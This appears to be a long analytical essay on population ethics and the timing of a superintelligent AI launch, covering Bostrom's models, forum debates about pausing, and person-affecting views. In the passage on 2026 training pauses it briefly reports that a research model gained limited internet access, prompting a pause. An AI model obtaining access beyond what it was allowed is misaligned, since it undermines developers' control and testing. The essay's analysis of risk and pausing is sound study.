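Discounting made the go/no-go model more cautious, but in the timing model it can work in either direction. Here is the best wait in the worked case (50% initial risk, 5% yearly progress) under different assumptions about discounting and about how good life is after the launch:

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% yearly discount |
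|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 8.8 years | 15.3 years |
| Twice as good | 8.5 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 8.3 years | 5 months |

If launching the AI would only make life longer, an impatient person has less to gain from it and more reason to protect the next few decades. If it would also make life much better, waiting means spending those decades with a lower quality of life, which an impatient person minds a great deal.

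However, the prospect of better lives can justify only a limited risk. In the worked case with a 3% discount rate, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above about 52%, no matter how much quality of life would improve. Once life after the launch is good enough, the decision depends on the chance of reaching it. When the risk is above that threshold, another year of research raises this chance enough to outweigh the harm of the delay.

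Bostrom then adds the mild risk aversion described earlier. When life becomes twice as good and the discount is 3%, his formula gives a wait of about 9 years instead of 5.7. He finds that the risk at launch usually falls only a little. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, it falls from about 25% to 21%.

### The ten-year pause

In the shared example, a presentist counts 8.2 billion people for a launch now and 7.58 billion for a launch after ten years. Multiplying each number by the chance of success gives the expected number of people who get the long life:

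- launch now: 0.70 × 8.2 = 5.74 billion
- pause with the large gain (15% risk): 0.85 × 7.58 = 6.44 billion
- pause with the small gain (27% risk): 0.73 × 7.58 = 5.53 billion

So a presentist should pause if the large gain is available and launch now if only the small one is. The break-even risk is 1 − 5.74/7.58, or about 24%, so a pause is worth it for people alive today if it cuts the risk by at least six percentage points. Presentism therefore does not automatically favour speed, even though it gives no weight to future generations.

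The conclusion changes if we use the constant death rate from Bostrom's model. At 2.5% a year, 22% of the people alive today would die within ten years, compared with about 8% at real death rates.

| | Real mortality | Constant 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among people alive today | 0.62 billion | 1.81 billion |
| Long lives if launched now | 5.74 billion | 5.74 billion |
| Long lives after a pause, large gain | 6.44 billion | 5.43 billion |
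| Long lives after a pause, small gain | 5.53 billion | 4.66 billion |
| Break-even risk | 24% | 10% |

With the constant rate, the pause has to cut the risk by two-thirds to be worth it, and halving it is no longer enough.

The 2.5% figure gives the right average lifespan but the wrong timing of deaths. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so only about 0.77% of the world's population died in 2025. A constant 2.5% rate moves many of those later deaths into the next few years, when a pause would take place. This hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching, but it makes every short or medium delay look about three times as deadly as it would be.

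Correcting the rate would also lengthen the wait that the timing model recommends. If 0.77% of people died each year, the best wait in the worked case would be 28 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch would be 12%. The 28-year estimate is too high, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But even at double the current rate, the best wait would be about 16 years. The short waits in Bostrom's tables therefore depend heavily on an assumption he made for simplicity.

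### The rule of one per cent a year

People on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum who argue about pausing AI often use the rule of thumb that, if only living people count, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts extinction risk by more than about one percentage point. The threshold is based on the share of people who die each year, which is a little under 1%.

The exact requirement is somewhat lower, because someone who dies during a pause loses only a chance of a long life; the launch might have killed them anyway. In the shared example, the ten-year pause has to cut the risk by 5.7 percentage points, or just under 0.6 points a year. With Bostrom's constant death rate, it would have to cut the risk by about two points a year.

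Barnett used similar arithmetic to argue against pausing. He supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that risk. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause, while the risk would fall by one percentage point. On those numbers, he is right that a presentist should not pause. If the initial risk is below about 7.6%, no ten-year pause can be worth it for people alive today, even if it eliminates the risk.

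Barnett's opponent accepted the arithmetic but expected a pause to reduce the risk by well over one percentage point a year. Population ethics can't settle that disagreement. The opponent, who was in his mid-twenties, also pointed out that delay would do him very little harm. Barnett replied that an American man of 25 has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45. That risk matters, but it averages about 0.2 percentage points a year, so a young man thinking only of himself should accept pauses that would leave the average person worse off.

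Habryka raised a different objection, that the rule would be disastrous as a standing policy. Anyone who always accepted a 1% chance of extinction to get AI a year earlier would probably cause human extinction within a century, since the chance of surviving a hundred such gambles is 37%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that people who want to live for a thousand years would not keep gambling like this. He expects them to face one big gamble, the launch of superintelligence, and few similar trade-offs after it. His answer seems right if the rule is used only to choose the date of a single launch, but Habryka's objection still applies to anyone who would use it for one dangerous technology after another.

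Greenblatt also thought a long delay could pass the test. On his view of the risks, waiting about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability would probably make sense even for someone who cared only about people now alive. In the meantime, people would use AI systems at or slightly below the level of top human experts, under strict control. Those systems might prevent or postpone many of the deaths that count against waiting. He added that the rule hardly matters for most of what he wants done today. He saw only about a 7% chance that the world will take even as much care as the rule justifies, and some useful measures, such as spending far more on safety research, need not cause much delay.

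Habryka thought that people who did not care about the future at all should probably see advanced AI as their best hope of living much longer. But he guessed that even they would be foolish to rush the way the world is now.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Whether a year of delay adds enough safety to justify it depends on when the delay happens. Bostrom expects safety research to progress much faster once the AI is ready to deploy, because researchers can then study the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones. They can test how it fails, and perhaps use it to help with the research. He calls this faster progress a "safety windfall".

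He therefore builds a second model with two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can yet launch superintelligent AI, and he assumes that research removes 5% or 10% of the risk each year. Phase 2 starts when the AI is ready and lasts for as long as its developers hold it back. He assumes that research in Phase 2 removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that.

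Suppose the AI will be ready in five years and the slower rates apply. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the risk is 39% when the AI is ready, 27% after a pause of 3.6 months and 20% after a pause of 1.3 years. The best time to launch is after the 1.3-year pause, when the fast progress ends. The table below shows the best pause for several starting risks, and the best launch date if the decision-maker can also speed up Phase 1. All the figures are based on the 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and mild risk aversion.

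| Risk of a launch today | Best pause once the AI is ready | Best launch date if development can go faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months from now |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years from now |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years from now |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.2 years from now |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 10 years from now |

If the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to build the AI immediately, if possible, and then hold it back for 1.3 years. It would launch five years earlier, but at a 26% risk instead of 20%. If the initial risk is 80% or more, it is better not to hurry, because the slow progress of Phase 1 is also worth having.

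Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that a ship should cross the open sea quickly and slow down for the dangerous manoeuvre at the dock. One LessWrong commenter compared it instead to a car that speeds towards a cliff and brakes at the last possible second.

The constant death rate affects this result too. In the five-year period of slower progress, waiting lowers a 20% launch risk by about one percentage point a year. For someone who does not discount the future, that is too little to justify waiting if 2.5% of people die each year, but enough if 0.77% do. With real death rates, that person should delay the launch for about six years instead of 1.3. At a 3% discount rate, 1.3 years is still about right, because impatience is then the main reason not to wait.

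Death rates could also change before the launch. Bostrom thinks a sudden change is more likely to raise them, because AI that is almost ready could help people make biological weapons or destabilise politics, whereas new medicines take years to reach most patients. If the death rate doubled, the 1.3-year pause would stay the same, and the 2.2-year pause for an 80% initial risk would shrink to 1.3 years. If medicine cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the 1.3-year pause would grow to 6.3 years.

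A commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, even though Bostrom admits it could considerably delay the best launch date. The complaint is fair, since the paper models the pace of safety research in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause late.

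#### Testing before the launch

In his last model, Bostrom drops the assumption that the decision-maker knows how dangerous the AI is. The initial risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 40% risk of catastrophe has a 40% chance of failing the test. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

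Even a crude test can be informative. If the AI is ready today, its average risk is 40% when researchers run the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best plan is therefore for developers to launch soon after a run of good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than to fix a date in advance. If the AI is ready in five years, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers do not have to hold back systems that keep passing.

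The overall gains are small, at most about 4% in his measure of welfare, though he points out that researchers could also learn from real tests what to fix. The gains disappear if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

#### Who would do the pausing

The advice is to hurry and then stop, but companies in a race will find hurrying much easier than stopping. If they fail to stop, then in the 50% case the AI would launch at the full 50% risk, with neither the five years of slow progress nor the windfall.

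Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new laws or enforcement, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months. That might cover the first 3.6 months of fast progress but probably not the year that follows. A government ban or an international agreement could last longer, but he worries that it might become permanent or push the work into secret or military projects. He suggests that if neither the United States nor China were ahead, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors verify compliance.

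OpenAI made two short pauses in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI reported in November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Together the pauses lasted less than a month, about a quarter of the shortest pause in the table above. Both came during development, when Bostrom mostly advises hurrying.

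The September pause points to a risk that his model leaves out. In the model, an AI can cause a catastrophe only when its developers launch it, so they can safely study a finished system for as long as they like. If a system can do serious harm while researchers are still testing it, finishing it quickly is itself risky, and the case for making it safer before it is finished is stronger.

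## Living people who might survive for millions of years

A presentist counts only people alive today, so the far future matters to them only if some of those people might live to see it. The models above already use a lifespan of 1,400 years, which Bostrom calls conservative. If some living people might survive for millions of years, most of their expected welfare could lie in the distant future, and a presentist would have to take it into account.

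### Surviving and getting there in time

The argument goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which starts with total utilitarianism. On this view, any delay in settling space is a loss. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives. But an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, would prevent nearly all potential future lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. A total utilitarian should therefore always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

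He then considers a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. If no living person will survive to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That would be a huge disaster, but roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be one important aim among several.

However, Bostrom argues that technological forecasts are too unreliable for anyone to put the chance of living people surviving that long below about 1%. A 1% chance of a billion good years is worth ten million years in expectation, so the 40 years are trivial by comparison. This argument works only if extra years and resources keep their value. Bostrom concedes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but suggests that longer life and greater mental powers might not lose value as money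 does.

The person-affecting utilitarian therefore wants humanity to avoid catastrophe and people now alive to live long enough to see the technology arrive. In the shared example, a presentist should accept a little under two years of delay to lower the risk by one percentage point, while a total utilitarian would accept ten million years. Longer lives do not narrow this gap, because they increase the value of reaching the launch and the value of surviving it in the same proportion.

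### How far anti-ageing could take someone

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen ask when the far future, meaning everything after the next 100 years, would matter most to a living person for that person's own sake. Their weak thesis is true of someone if our acts affect that person's expected welfare mostly through the far future. Their strong thesis is true if the far future matters overwhelmingly more than the next 100 years. Roughly, the weak thesis holds if the person has more expected years of life after the next century than during it, and the strong thesis holds if the person has 10,000 times as many.

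People who did not age could still die from accidents or infections. In the United States in 2019, 0.13% of people aged 30 to 31 died. If that risk stayed constant, a person would live about 770 years on average, with a 27% chance of reaching 1,000 and about two chances in a million of reaching 10,000. These figures leave out wars and global catastrophes.

Suppose that anti-ageing has a probability q of working for someone who would otherwise live 50 more years. If it works, that person can expect about 94 years of life during the next century and 675 after it. The later years outnumber the earlier ones when

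675q > 94q + 50(1 − q)

This is true if q is above about 8%, so the weak thesis does not require much optimism. The strong thesis requires much more, because even if anti-ageing were certain to work, the yearly risk of death would also have to fall to one in a million. Cryonics, which means freezing a body or brain in the hope of reviving it later, would not be enough either, because an accident could still destroy the revived brain.

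Very long lives might also become dull. The philosopher Larry Temkin notes that he no longer much enjoys his favourite rock music because he has heard it so often. In response, Gustafsson and Kosonen recommend trying new music.

### Uploading and what matters in survival

Gustafsson and Kosonen support the strong thesis by appealing to uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and simulating it on a computer. The simulation might run for a very long time, but it would have to be conscious to have any welfare, at least if welfare consists of experiences. The person would also need a self-interested reason to care about the simulation, and whether they have one depends on what matters in survival.

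Many philosophers think what matters is psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping memories and other mental connections. On this view, an upload could be as good as ordinary survival. Others think the same brain must continue, in which case uploading is no better than death. Still others think the same stream of consciousness must continue. Barry Dainton has suggested that it could if surgeons gradually replaced the brain with digital parts.

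Even on the psychological view, an immortal upload may be worth little to the original person. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that the connection between a person and their later self weakens as memories fade, and that its strength over many years is the product of its strength from each year to the next. If 99% of a person's psychology carries over each year, an endless life is worth only 99 years of full concern, about 63 of them in the first century. This is too little to satisfy even the weak thesis, and the strong thesis would need 99.9999% to carry over each year.

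Fading would affect people with biological bodies too. A 1% yearly loss has the same effect as a 1% discount rate. In the worked timing example, with a 50% initial risk and 5% yearly safety progress, this loss would lengthen the best wait from 8.8 to about 11 years.

Copying could make up for the fading. Suppose that a person can choose among these futures, in which every year is equally good:

| Future | First upload | Second upload |
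|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | none |
| A+ | 4 years | 1 year |
| B | 3 years | 3 years |

If we add up the years, B is best. If we instead treat copying as a lottery over which upload the person becomes, B is worth three years and A is worth four. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue for adding up the years. They reason that A+ is at least as good for the person as A, because it only adds a good year, and that B is better than A+, because the person loses one year and gains two. It follows that B is better than A.

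The lottery approach also gives implausible results when some lives are bad. Three uploads with welfare of 13, 1 and 1 have an average of 5, while two with 13 and −1 have an average of 6. The approach therefore implies that it would be better for someone to have one extra copy with a bad life than two with mildly happy lives.

If the benefits of having copies add up, each copy has reason to make more, and their growing number could outweigh the fading connection to the original person. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that even a small chance of this makes the strong thesis true of some living people. They accept that adding the benefits has an awkward consequence, which is that for any number of copies with excellent lives, a large enough number with lives barely worth living would be better for the original person.

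Many people think it is fanatical to let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit dominate a decision. Proponents of this reasoning reply that people who reject expected value are vulnerable to "money pumps", series of trades that leave them worse off for certain. They are less sure how to answer a statistical worry. Someone who will live for a million years will spend nearly all of that time much older than they are now, so finding yourself still young is some evidence that you will not live that long.

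### What unlimited lives do to the launch date

Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that people who accept their argument should be willing to take greater existential risks with AI, since faster progress makes life extension more likely to arrive in time. Bostrom's models let us calculate how much greater those risks could be. The table applies the models to increasingly long lives, without discounting, and uses the worked case for the last two columns.

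| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Best wait | Risk at the best launch date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 8.8 years | 31.8% |
| 10,000 years | 99.6% | 8.3 years | 32.6% |
| 1 million years | 99.996% | 8.2 years | 32.8% |
| No limit | anything below 100% | 8.2 years | 32.8% |

Longer lives make it almost impossible to justify never launching, but they bring the best launch date forward by only about seven months. As with a better quality of life, the best date becomes the one that gives people the highest chance of living until the launch and surviving it. In the worked case, that chance is 50% for a launch today, 55% after 8.2 years and 42% after 30 years. At the best date, another year of research would raise the chance of surviving the launch by about 2.5%, but about 2.5% of people would die while waiting.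 Neither figure depends on how long the survivors would live.

With million-year lives, the average person would lose about 47,000 expected years if AI were launched today instead of at the best date. Such long lives raise the stakes, but this is as much a reason to avoid launching too early as too late.

The result does not depend on Bostrom's high death rate. If 0.77% of people die each year, the best wait falls from 28 years to 26. In the shared example, the length of life cancels out. For people who discount the future at 3% a year, an unlimited life is worth about 33 years, which is less than one year more than a 1,400-year life is worth.

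The argument for taking more risk with AI depends on AI being the only way to get life extension in time. If ordinary medicine cut the yearly risk of death to 0.13% before the launch, the best wait in the worked case would be about 59 years, even if AI then offered unlimited life, and the risk at launch would be 2.5%. Reliable cryonics would also reduce the harm of waiting, because people who died during a pause could still benefit. Someone persuaded by Gustafsson and Kosonen might therefore do better to fund research on ageing than to hurry AI.

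A critic of their paper argues that the thesis makes almost no practical difference, because anyone alive today will find out within a normal lifetime whether radical life extension works, and can wait until then to plan for their six-hundredth year. Preparing now would waste part of a life that may be short. Even donating to research on ageing is ordinary prudence, since it benefits the donor only if the research succeeds within their lifetime.

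This is a good reply to anyone considering 900-year plans, but it does not apply to the launch decision, because people who die before the launch or as a result of it cannot revise their plans later. The critic makes a similar exception for death and irreversible injury. Still, the reply fits the table well, since a person choosing a launch date also has little need to know how long life would last afterwards.

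### When one living person becomes many

Thornley argues that copying makes it very hard for person-affecting views to say who is "extra", or outside the group whose good lives count. He imagines that surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body, creating Lefty and Righty. Both would have her memories and continue her stream of consciousness. The numbers show the welfare in each stretch of life:

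| Option | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

If Lefty and Righty are both extra people, a strict person-affecting view compares Anna's 80 with her 70 and forbids Split A. But if only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would seem to have gained a long and wonderful continuation of her life, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could turn this gain into a loss. If it doesn't, the view forbids something that is better for Anna and good for everyone else, so it hardly counts as person-affecting.

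Lefty and Righty could be exactly alike, so treating only one of them as extra would be arbitrary. Counting each at half weight seems fairer, but it gives Split C a score of 70, below 80. Thornley argues that Split C is still better for Anna. Split B would be better than no split even if only Lefty survived, and Righty's good life does not make it worse. Split C is better than Split B because its total welfare is higher and more equally distributed.

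The remaining option is to count both in full, as Gustafsson and Kosonen do. But then person-affecting views lose much of their advantage over the total view. They can require us to replace wonderful lives with a huge number of copies whose lives are barely worth living, or to make a happy copy of one person instead of relieving another person's suffering. A defender can reply that copying at least benefits the person copied, but Thornley finds this little comfort, especially when the person suffering is someone else.

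Counting copies in full can also change the verdict on a pause. Suppose the computers available after a successful launch can run ten trillion copies, which the survivors share equally. Each person gets about 1,200 copies if 8.2 billion people reach the launch, and about 1,300 if only 7.58 billion do. The total number of copies is the same, so on a view that adds up their welfare, the 0.62 billion deaths during the pause make almost no difference. The break-even risk rises from 24% to 30%, and any reduction in risk justifies the pause. If each person could have only a fixed number of copies, the break-even risk would stay at 24%.

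Few presentists would welcome this kind of caution. By the same reasoning, it would hardly matter if all but one of the people alive today died before the launch, as long as copies of the survivor filled the computers. The argument in *Astronomical Waste* has a similar problem if resources never lose their value, because fewer survivors would each have a larger share. A presentist who wants to keep the aim of getting living people there in time has to care about how many of them benefit as well as about total welfare.

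### Distant aliens

Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever we do, and some of those people may not be human. Our choices soon change which children are born on Earth, but no influence can travel faster than light, and some galaxies we could affect are billions of light years away. If those galaxies are inhabited, our choices cannot change who is born there until the first signals from Earth arrive. If the inhabitants live for centuries or longer, many of those born before those signals arrive could still be alive when a civilisation from Earth makes contact. A necessitarian would then have reason to care about humanity's distant descendants as a means of helping these inhabitants, even though the descendants would not count.

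These aliens could vastly outnumber living humans, and they might lose little by waiting. If their yearly death rate were 0.07%, only about 0.7% of them would die during a ten-year delay in contact. A pause would then be worthwhile for them if it lowered a 30% launch risk by just half a percentage point, so even the small gain in the shared example would be enough. This assumes that contact would benefit them and that a failed launch would prevent it. However, an AI that had killed humanity might still spread through space, and its safety would then matter much more to the aliens than when it arrived.

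## A policy that changes which children are born

Necessitarians and presentists give almost the same answer about a ten-year pause in AI. Necessitarians hope to avoid the worst fault of presentism, since they can count the child in Parfit's wood, who will exist with or without the broken glass. But hardly any of the 1.3 billion children born during the pause would also exist without it, so necessitarians count few of them and are hardly more cautious than presentists.

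### From AI policy to conception

The British miners' strike of 1974 caused television to close down an hour early. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit says this changed the timing of thousands of conceptions, and therefore which children were born.

A decision about the pace of AI would affect far more people than the strike did. If governments announced a ten-year pause tomorrow, investors would sell shares, engineers would look for other jobs, and builders would stay at home instead of moving to a new data centre site. Hundreds of millions of people would stay up late reading the news. If superintelligence arrived tomorrow instead, daily life would change even more.

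The disturbance to each couple can be tiny. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) says that about 200 million sperm compete to fertilise an egg, and that a difference of a few milliseconds probably changes which one succeeds. A driver who slightly delays enough other drivers may therefore change who is born. Each new child then disturbs other people's days. The 2018 forum essay *How fragile was history?* calls this "horizontal contagion" and suggests that none of us would be here if Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the next morning.

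The same essay suggests that we might still predict population growth and some technological progress in a world where a sibling had taken each person's place. So a forecast of 1.3 billion births can be good under a variety of policies, even if different children are born under each one.

One commenter on the essay argued that nobody should care about this effect, since we cannot tell whether the replacements will be better or worse off. That is a good answer for someone who counts everyone's welfare equally. For a necessitarian, however, neither child counts if the policy determines which of them is born.

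### How fast the difference spreads

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, expects an almost entirely different population within several centuries, broadly in line with Parfit's estimate of two centuries. Neither estimate is based on measurement, and both concern the distant future. To judge a ten-year pause, we would need to know how far the effect spreads within months or years, which is much less certain.

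About 132 million children are born each year, so roughly 360,000 conceptions a day lead to a birth. Each has two parents, so on any given day about one person in 11,000 conceives a child who will later be born. If a company's decision slightly changes one day for 11,000 people, it will affect, on average, one person who conceives such a child that day. News that reaches a billion people will affect the parents in tens of thousands of that day's conceptions. These changes will also slightly alter people's later days and the days of those they meet.

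A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that many small disruptions have no lasting effect. For example, someone who stops to chat on the way to work may only lose ten minutes they would have wasted before their first meeting. A minor decision, such as one company postponing one product, might therefore take longer to affect which children are born. The objection matters less in a choice between launching superintelligence and pausing it worldwide, because those two futures differ for nearly everyone from the start.

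How quickly a policy changes who is born also depends on what makes someone the same person. Parfit's one-month margin is deliberately cautious. The Petrie-Flom Center (2018) explains that he saw a child from the same egg and a different sperm as a less clear case, since that child would have had some of his genes. If such a child would have been him, delaying conception by an hour would not change who is born. A policy would have to move conceptions into another month, when the egg would be different, or bring different couples together, so its effect would spread more slowly.

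### Necessary people in the shared example

Only children already conceived when we choose are clearly the same people under both policies. Nine months of births at the current rate come to about 0.1 billion. If we add them to both sides, the expected number of people who count and get the long life is:

- launch now: 0.70 × 8.3 = 5.81 billion
- launch after the pause: (1 − r) × 7.68 billion

The break-even risk is about 24%, the same as for a presentist, and strict comparativism gives this answer too. Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people therefore makes little difference to his results, at least for necessitarians who ignore distant, very long-lived aliens.

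Even a large error about how quickly the policy changes which children are born would hardly matter here. Suppose the policy changed nobody's identity, so that the same 1.3 billion children would be born after a successful launch now as during a pause. If we count them all in full, the totals become 0.70 × 9.5 and (1 − r) × 8.88, and the break-even risk rises only to 25%. These children would benefit from a pause that made the launch safer, and they would not die while waiting, but the 8.2 billion people already alive greatly outnumber them.

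### A launch that could end all births

The 25% figure leaves out a second problem. A launch now has a 30% chance of killing everyone, in which case no more children would be born. So even if AI policy had no effect on which sperm met which egg, no later child would be certain to exist under every option. Necessitarians therefore have to explain what "exists whichever option we choose" means when the outcome is uncertain.

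On a strict reading of necessitarianism, people count only if they exist in every outcome that might happen. No later child meets this condition, so the break-even risk is 24%. But this reading excludes far too many people. An asteroid might destroy humanity before the child walks in the wood, so that child would not count either, and it would be acceptable to leave the glass, the verdict necessitarians wanted to avoid.

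A better reading takes the uncertain facts one case at a time. It holds fixed how dangerous the AI would be at each date, and asks who would then exist under both options. With the large gain from pausing, and with everyone's identity still held fixed, there are three cases:

| How dangerous the AI is | Probability | Do the later children exist under both options? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe now and after the pause | 70% | yes |
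| Deadly now, safe after the pause | 15% | no |
| Deadly now and after the pause | 15% | no |

If the AI is safe at both dates, the children count, but they get long lives whether or not we pause. If it is deadly now and safe later, only the pause would give them long lives, but they do not count, because launching now would prevent them from existing. The later children therefore count only when our choice makes no difference to them, and the break-even risk is still 24%. This reading does protect the child in the wood, because the child exists with or without the glass in every case where humanity survives the century.

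A more lenient reading counts anyone who is likely to exist under each option. In the version with fixed identities, the later children would have a 70% chance of existing if we launched now, so they might qualify, and the break-even risk would be 25%. But this calculation counts never being born as a loss of 1,400 years, and most people with person-affecting views deny that it is a loss. The lenient reading also needs a cut-off for who is likely to exist. With a cut-off of 50%, if the risk of launching now rose from 30% to 60%, the children's chance of existing would fall to 40% and they would no longer count, even though the danger to them had doubled.

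### How the list of options affects the answer

As in the case of Beth's schooling, who counts also depends on what else we could do. Suppose that a ten-year pause would cut the risk to 25%, and that there are two plans for sharing the benefits of a successful launch afterwards. An equal plan gives everyone 1,400 more years. A seniority plan gives 1,500 years to people alive today and only 600 to children born during the pause. Nobody will learn which plan the government has chosen until the launch, so the same children are born under both. The expected years of life, in billions, are:

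| Option | People alive today | Children born during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 8,036 | do not exist |
| Pause, equal plan | 7,959 | 1,365 |
| Pause, seniority plan | 8,528 | 585 |

(Other children would be born after a successful launch now, but they exist under only one option, so neither necessitarians nor strict comparativists count them.)

If the pause has already been agreed and only the two plans are available, the children exist either way. A necessitarian counts them and prefers the equal plan, by 9,324 billion years to 9,113 billion. If launching now is also an option, the children no longer count. The seniority plan is then best and the equal plan is worst, although neither plan has changed.

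Strict comparativists always prefer the equal plan to the seniority plan, because they consider only two options at a time. But they also prefer the seniority plan to launching now, and launching now to the equal plan, so their preferences form a cycle like the one with Xavier, Yolanda and Zoe.

### Policies that leave later people worse off

So far, leaving out later children has barely changed the break-even risk. Leaving them out matters much more when a policy affects how well later generations live. Parfit imagines a community that depletes its resources, so that people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. As with Ann, the policy is not worse for the people who live after the decline, because their lives are still worth living and they would otherwise never have existed.

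An AI launch could have the same structure. A rushed launch might give living people long and excellent lives but leave a small group in permanent control, so that everyone born later has a mediocre life. A careful launch would have led to much better lives, but for different people. Necessitarians and other supporters of narrow views cannot object to the rushed launch on behalf of those later people. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a cruder example, in which someone buries millions of landmines set to explode in 200 years. If the victims have good lives overall and would not otherwise have existed, supporters of a narrow view have trouble explaining what is wrong with burying the mines.

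Parfit imagines two medical programmes, each of which would prevent 1,000 children a year from being born with a disability. One treats women during pregnancy, so the same children are born healthy. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different, healthy children are born. There is money for only one. Parfit is inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile, and would choose the second if it prevented a few more cases, though he admits that some people do not share his intuition. On a necessitarian view, the second programme does nothing for any child who counts, however many cases it prevents.

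Giving later people mediocre lives is not enough to show that the rushed launch wrongs them, as Parfit's example of two fourteen-year-old girls illustrates. Both have a child now and give the child a poor start in life. One could have waited and given a later child a better start, while the other was about to become infertile. Although the effects on the two children are the same, only the first girl seems open to criticism, because she could have had a different child with a better life, a comparison that narrow views ignore.

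Some philosophers accept the result. They ask how a policy can be worse if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. Wilkinson finds this compelling at first sight but argues that it has serious theoretical drawbacks. Suppose that a rushed launch gives 8 billion living people a welfare of 100 and 80 billion later people a welfare of 40. A careful launch gives the living people 90 and a different 80 billion people 90 as well. The careful launch has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality. Anyone who denies that it is better must say that something besides these three things matters. Defenders of narrow views can answer that it also matters whether anyone is worse off. But they must then let a small loss to 8 billion people decide which launch is better, however much better the lives of later generations could be.

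Others give up claims about which outcome is better and make claims only about what we may do. David Boonin argues that if we can create either a person with a very good life or a different person with a much worse life that is still worth living, both choices are permissible. Risberg objects in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* that Boonin's argument would also permit us to create a person whose life is not worth living. If Risberg is right, the argument permits much more than most supporters of narrow views want.

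A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests a compromise in which people can care mainly about those who exist or are sure to exist, as long as they also give possible people some minimal consideration. It would be careless to create someone with a barely good life if we could just as easily create someone with a wonderful one, but it may be acceptable if waiting would be a real sacrifice. On this view, AI developers should protect later generations when living people would lose almost nothing as a result. They probably wouldn't have to accept a pause during which 620 million people die, although the writer gives no exact limit.

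### Expanded Non-Identity

Thornley, who used the division of Anna's brain against person-affecting views, has another argument aimed at narrow views in particular. In a case called Expanded Non-Identity, there are three ways to create one or both of two possible people:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | does not exist |
| 2 | does not exist | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

A life at welfare level 1 is barely good, a life at 10 is mediocre and a life at 100 is wonderful. If only options 1 and 2 are available, a narrow view permits either, because neither is worse for anyone. Thornley asks what the view should permit when option 3 is added, and argues that every answer is implausible.

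If option 1 is still permissible, we may choose it even though option 3 is better for Amy, adds only a good life and makes everyone equal. If option 3 is permissible, we may take 90 units of welfare from Bobby just to create Amy with a mediocre life. Bobby's loss could be far greater, since his welfare in option 2 could be as high as we like.

If only option 2 is permissible, then adding option 3 makes option 1 wrong, even though option 3 is also wrong. Thornley compares this to a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. When the waiter returns to say there is also cherry, Morgenbesser switches to blueberry.

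Nobody exists in all three options, so a necessitarian counts nobody and, other things being equal, must permit all three. This means accepting both of the first two implausible verdicts. For a strict comparativist, option 3 beats option 1 because Amy does better, and option 2 beats option 3 because Bobby does better. Nothing beats option 2, so the comparativist is in the same position as Morgenbesser.

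A forum critic who is sympathetic to narrow views did not find this position strange. Morgenbesser's order is funny because nothing explains his change of mind, whereas a narrow view does explain the change in this case. Meacham's measure of harm makes the explanation precise, if we leave out his pairing of different people. When only options 1 and 2 are available, Amy's welfare of 1 in option 1 is the best she could have, so option 1 doesn't harm her. Once option 3 is also available, option 1 leaves Amy 9 units below the best she could have, option 3 leaves Bobby 90 units below the best he could have, and option 2 harms nobody.

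The critic also argued that the waiter gives Morgenbesser new information, and that people often have to change their plans when they learn something new. This second reply is weaker, because we learn nothing new from option 3 about how well Amy would live under option 1 or Bobby under option 2. Option 3 matters only if a person's claims depend on which options are available, which is the point in dispute.

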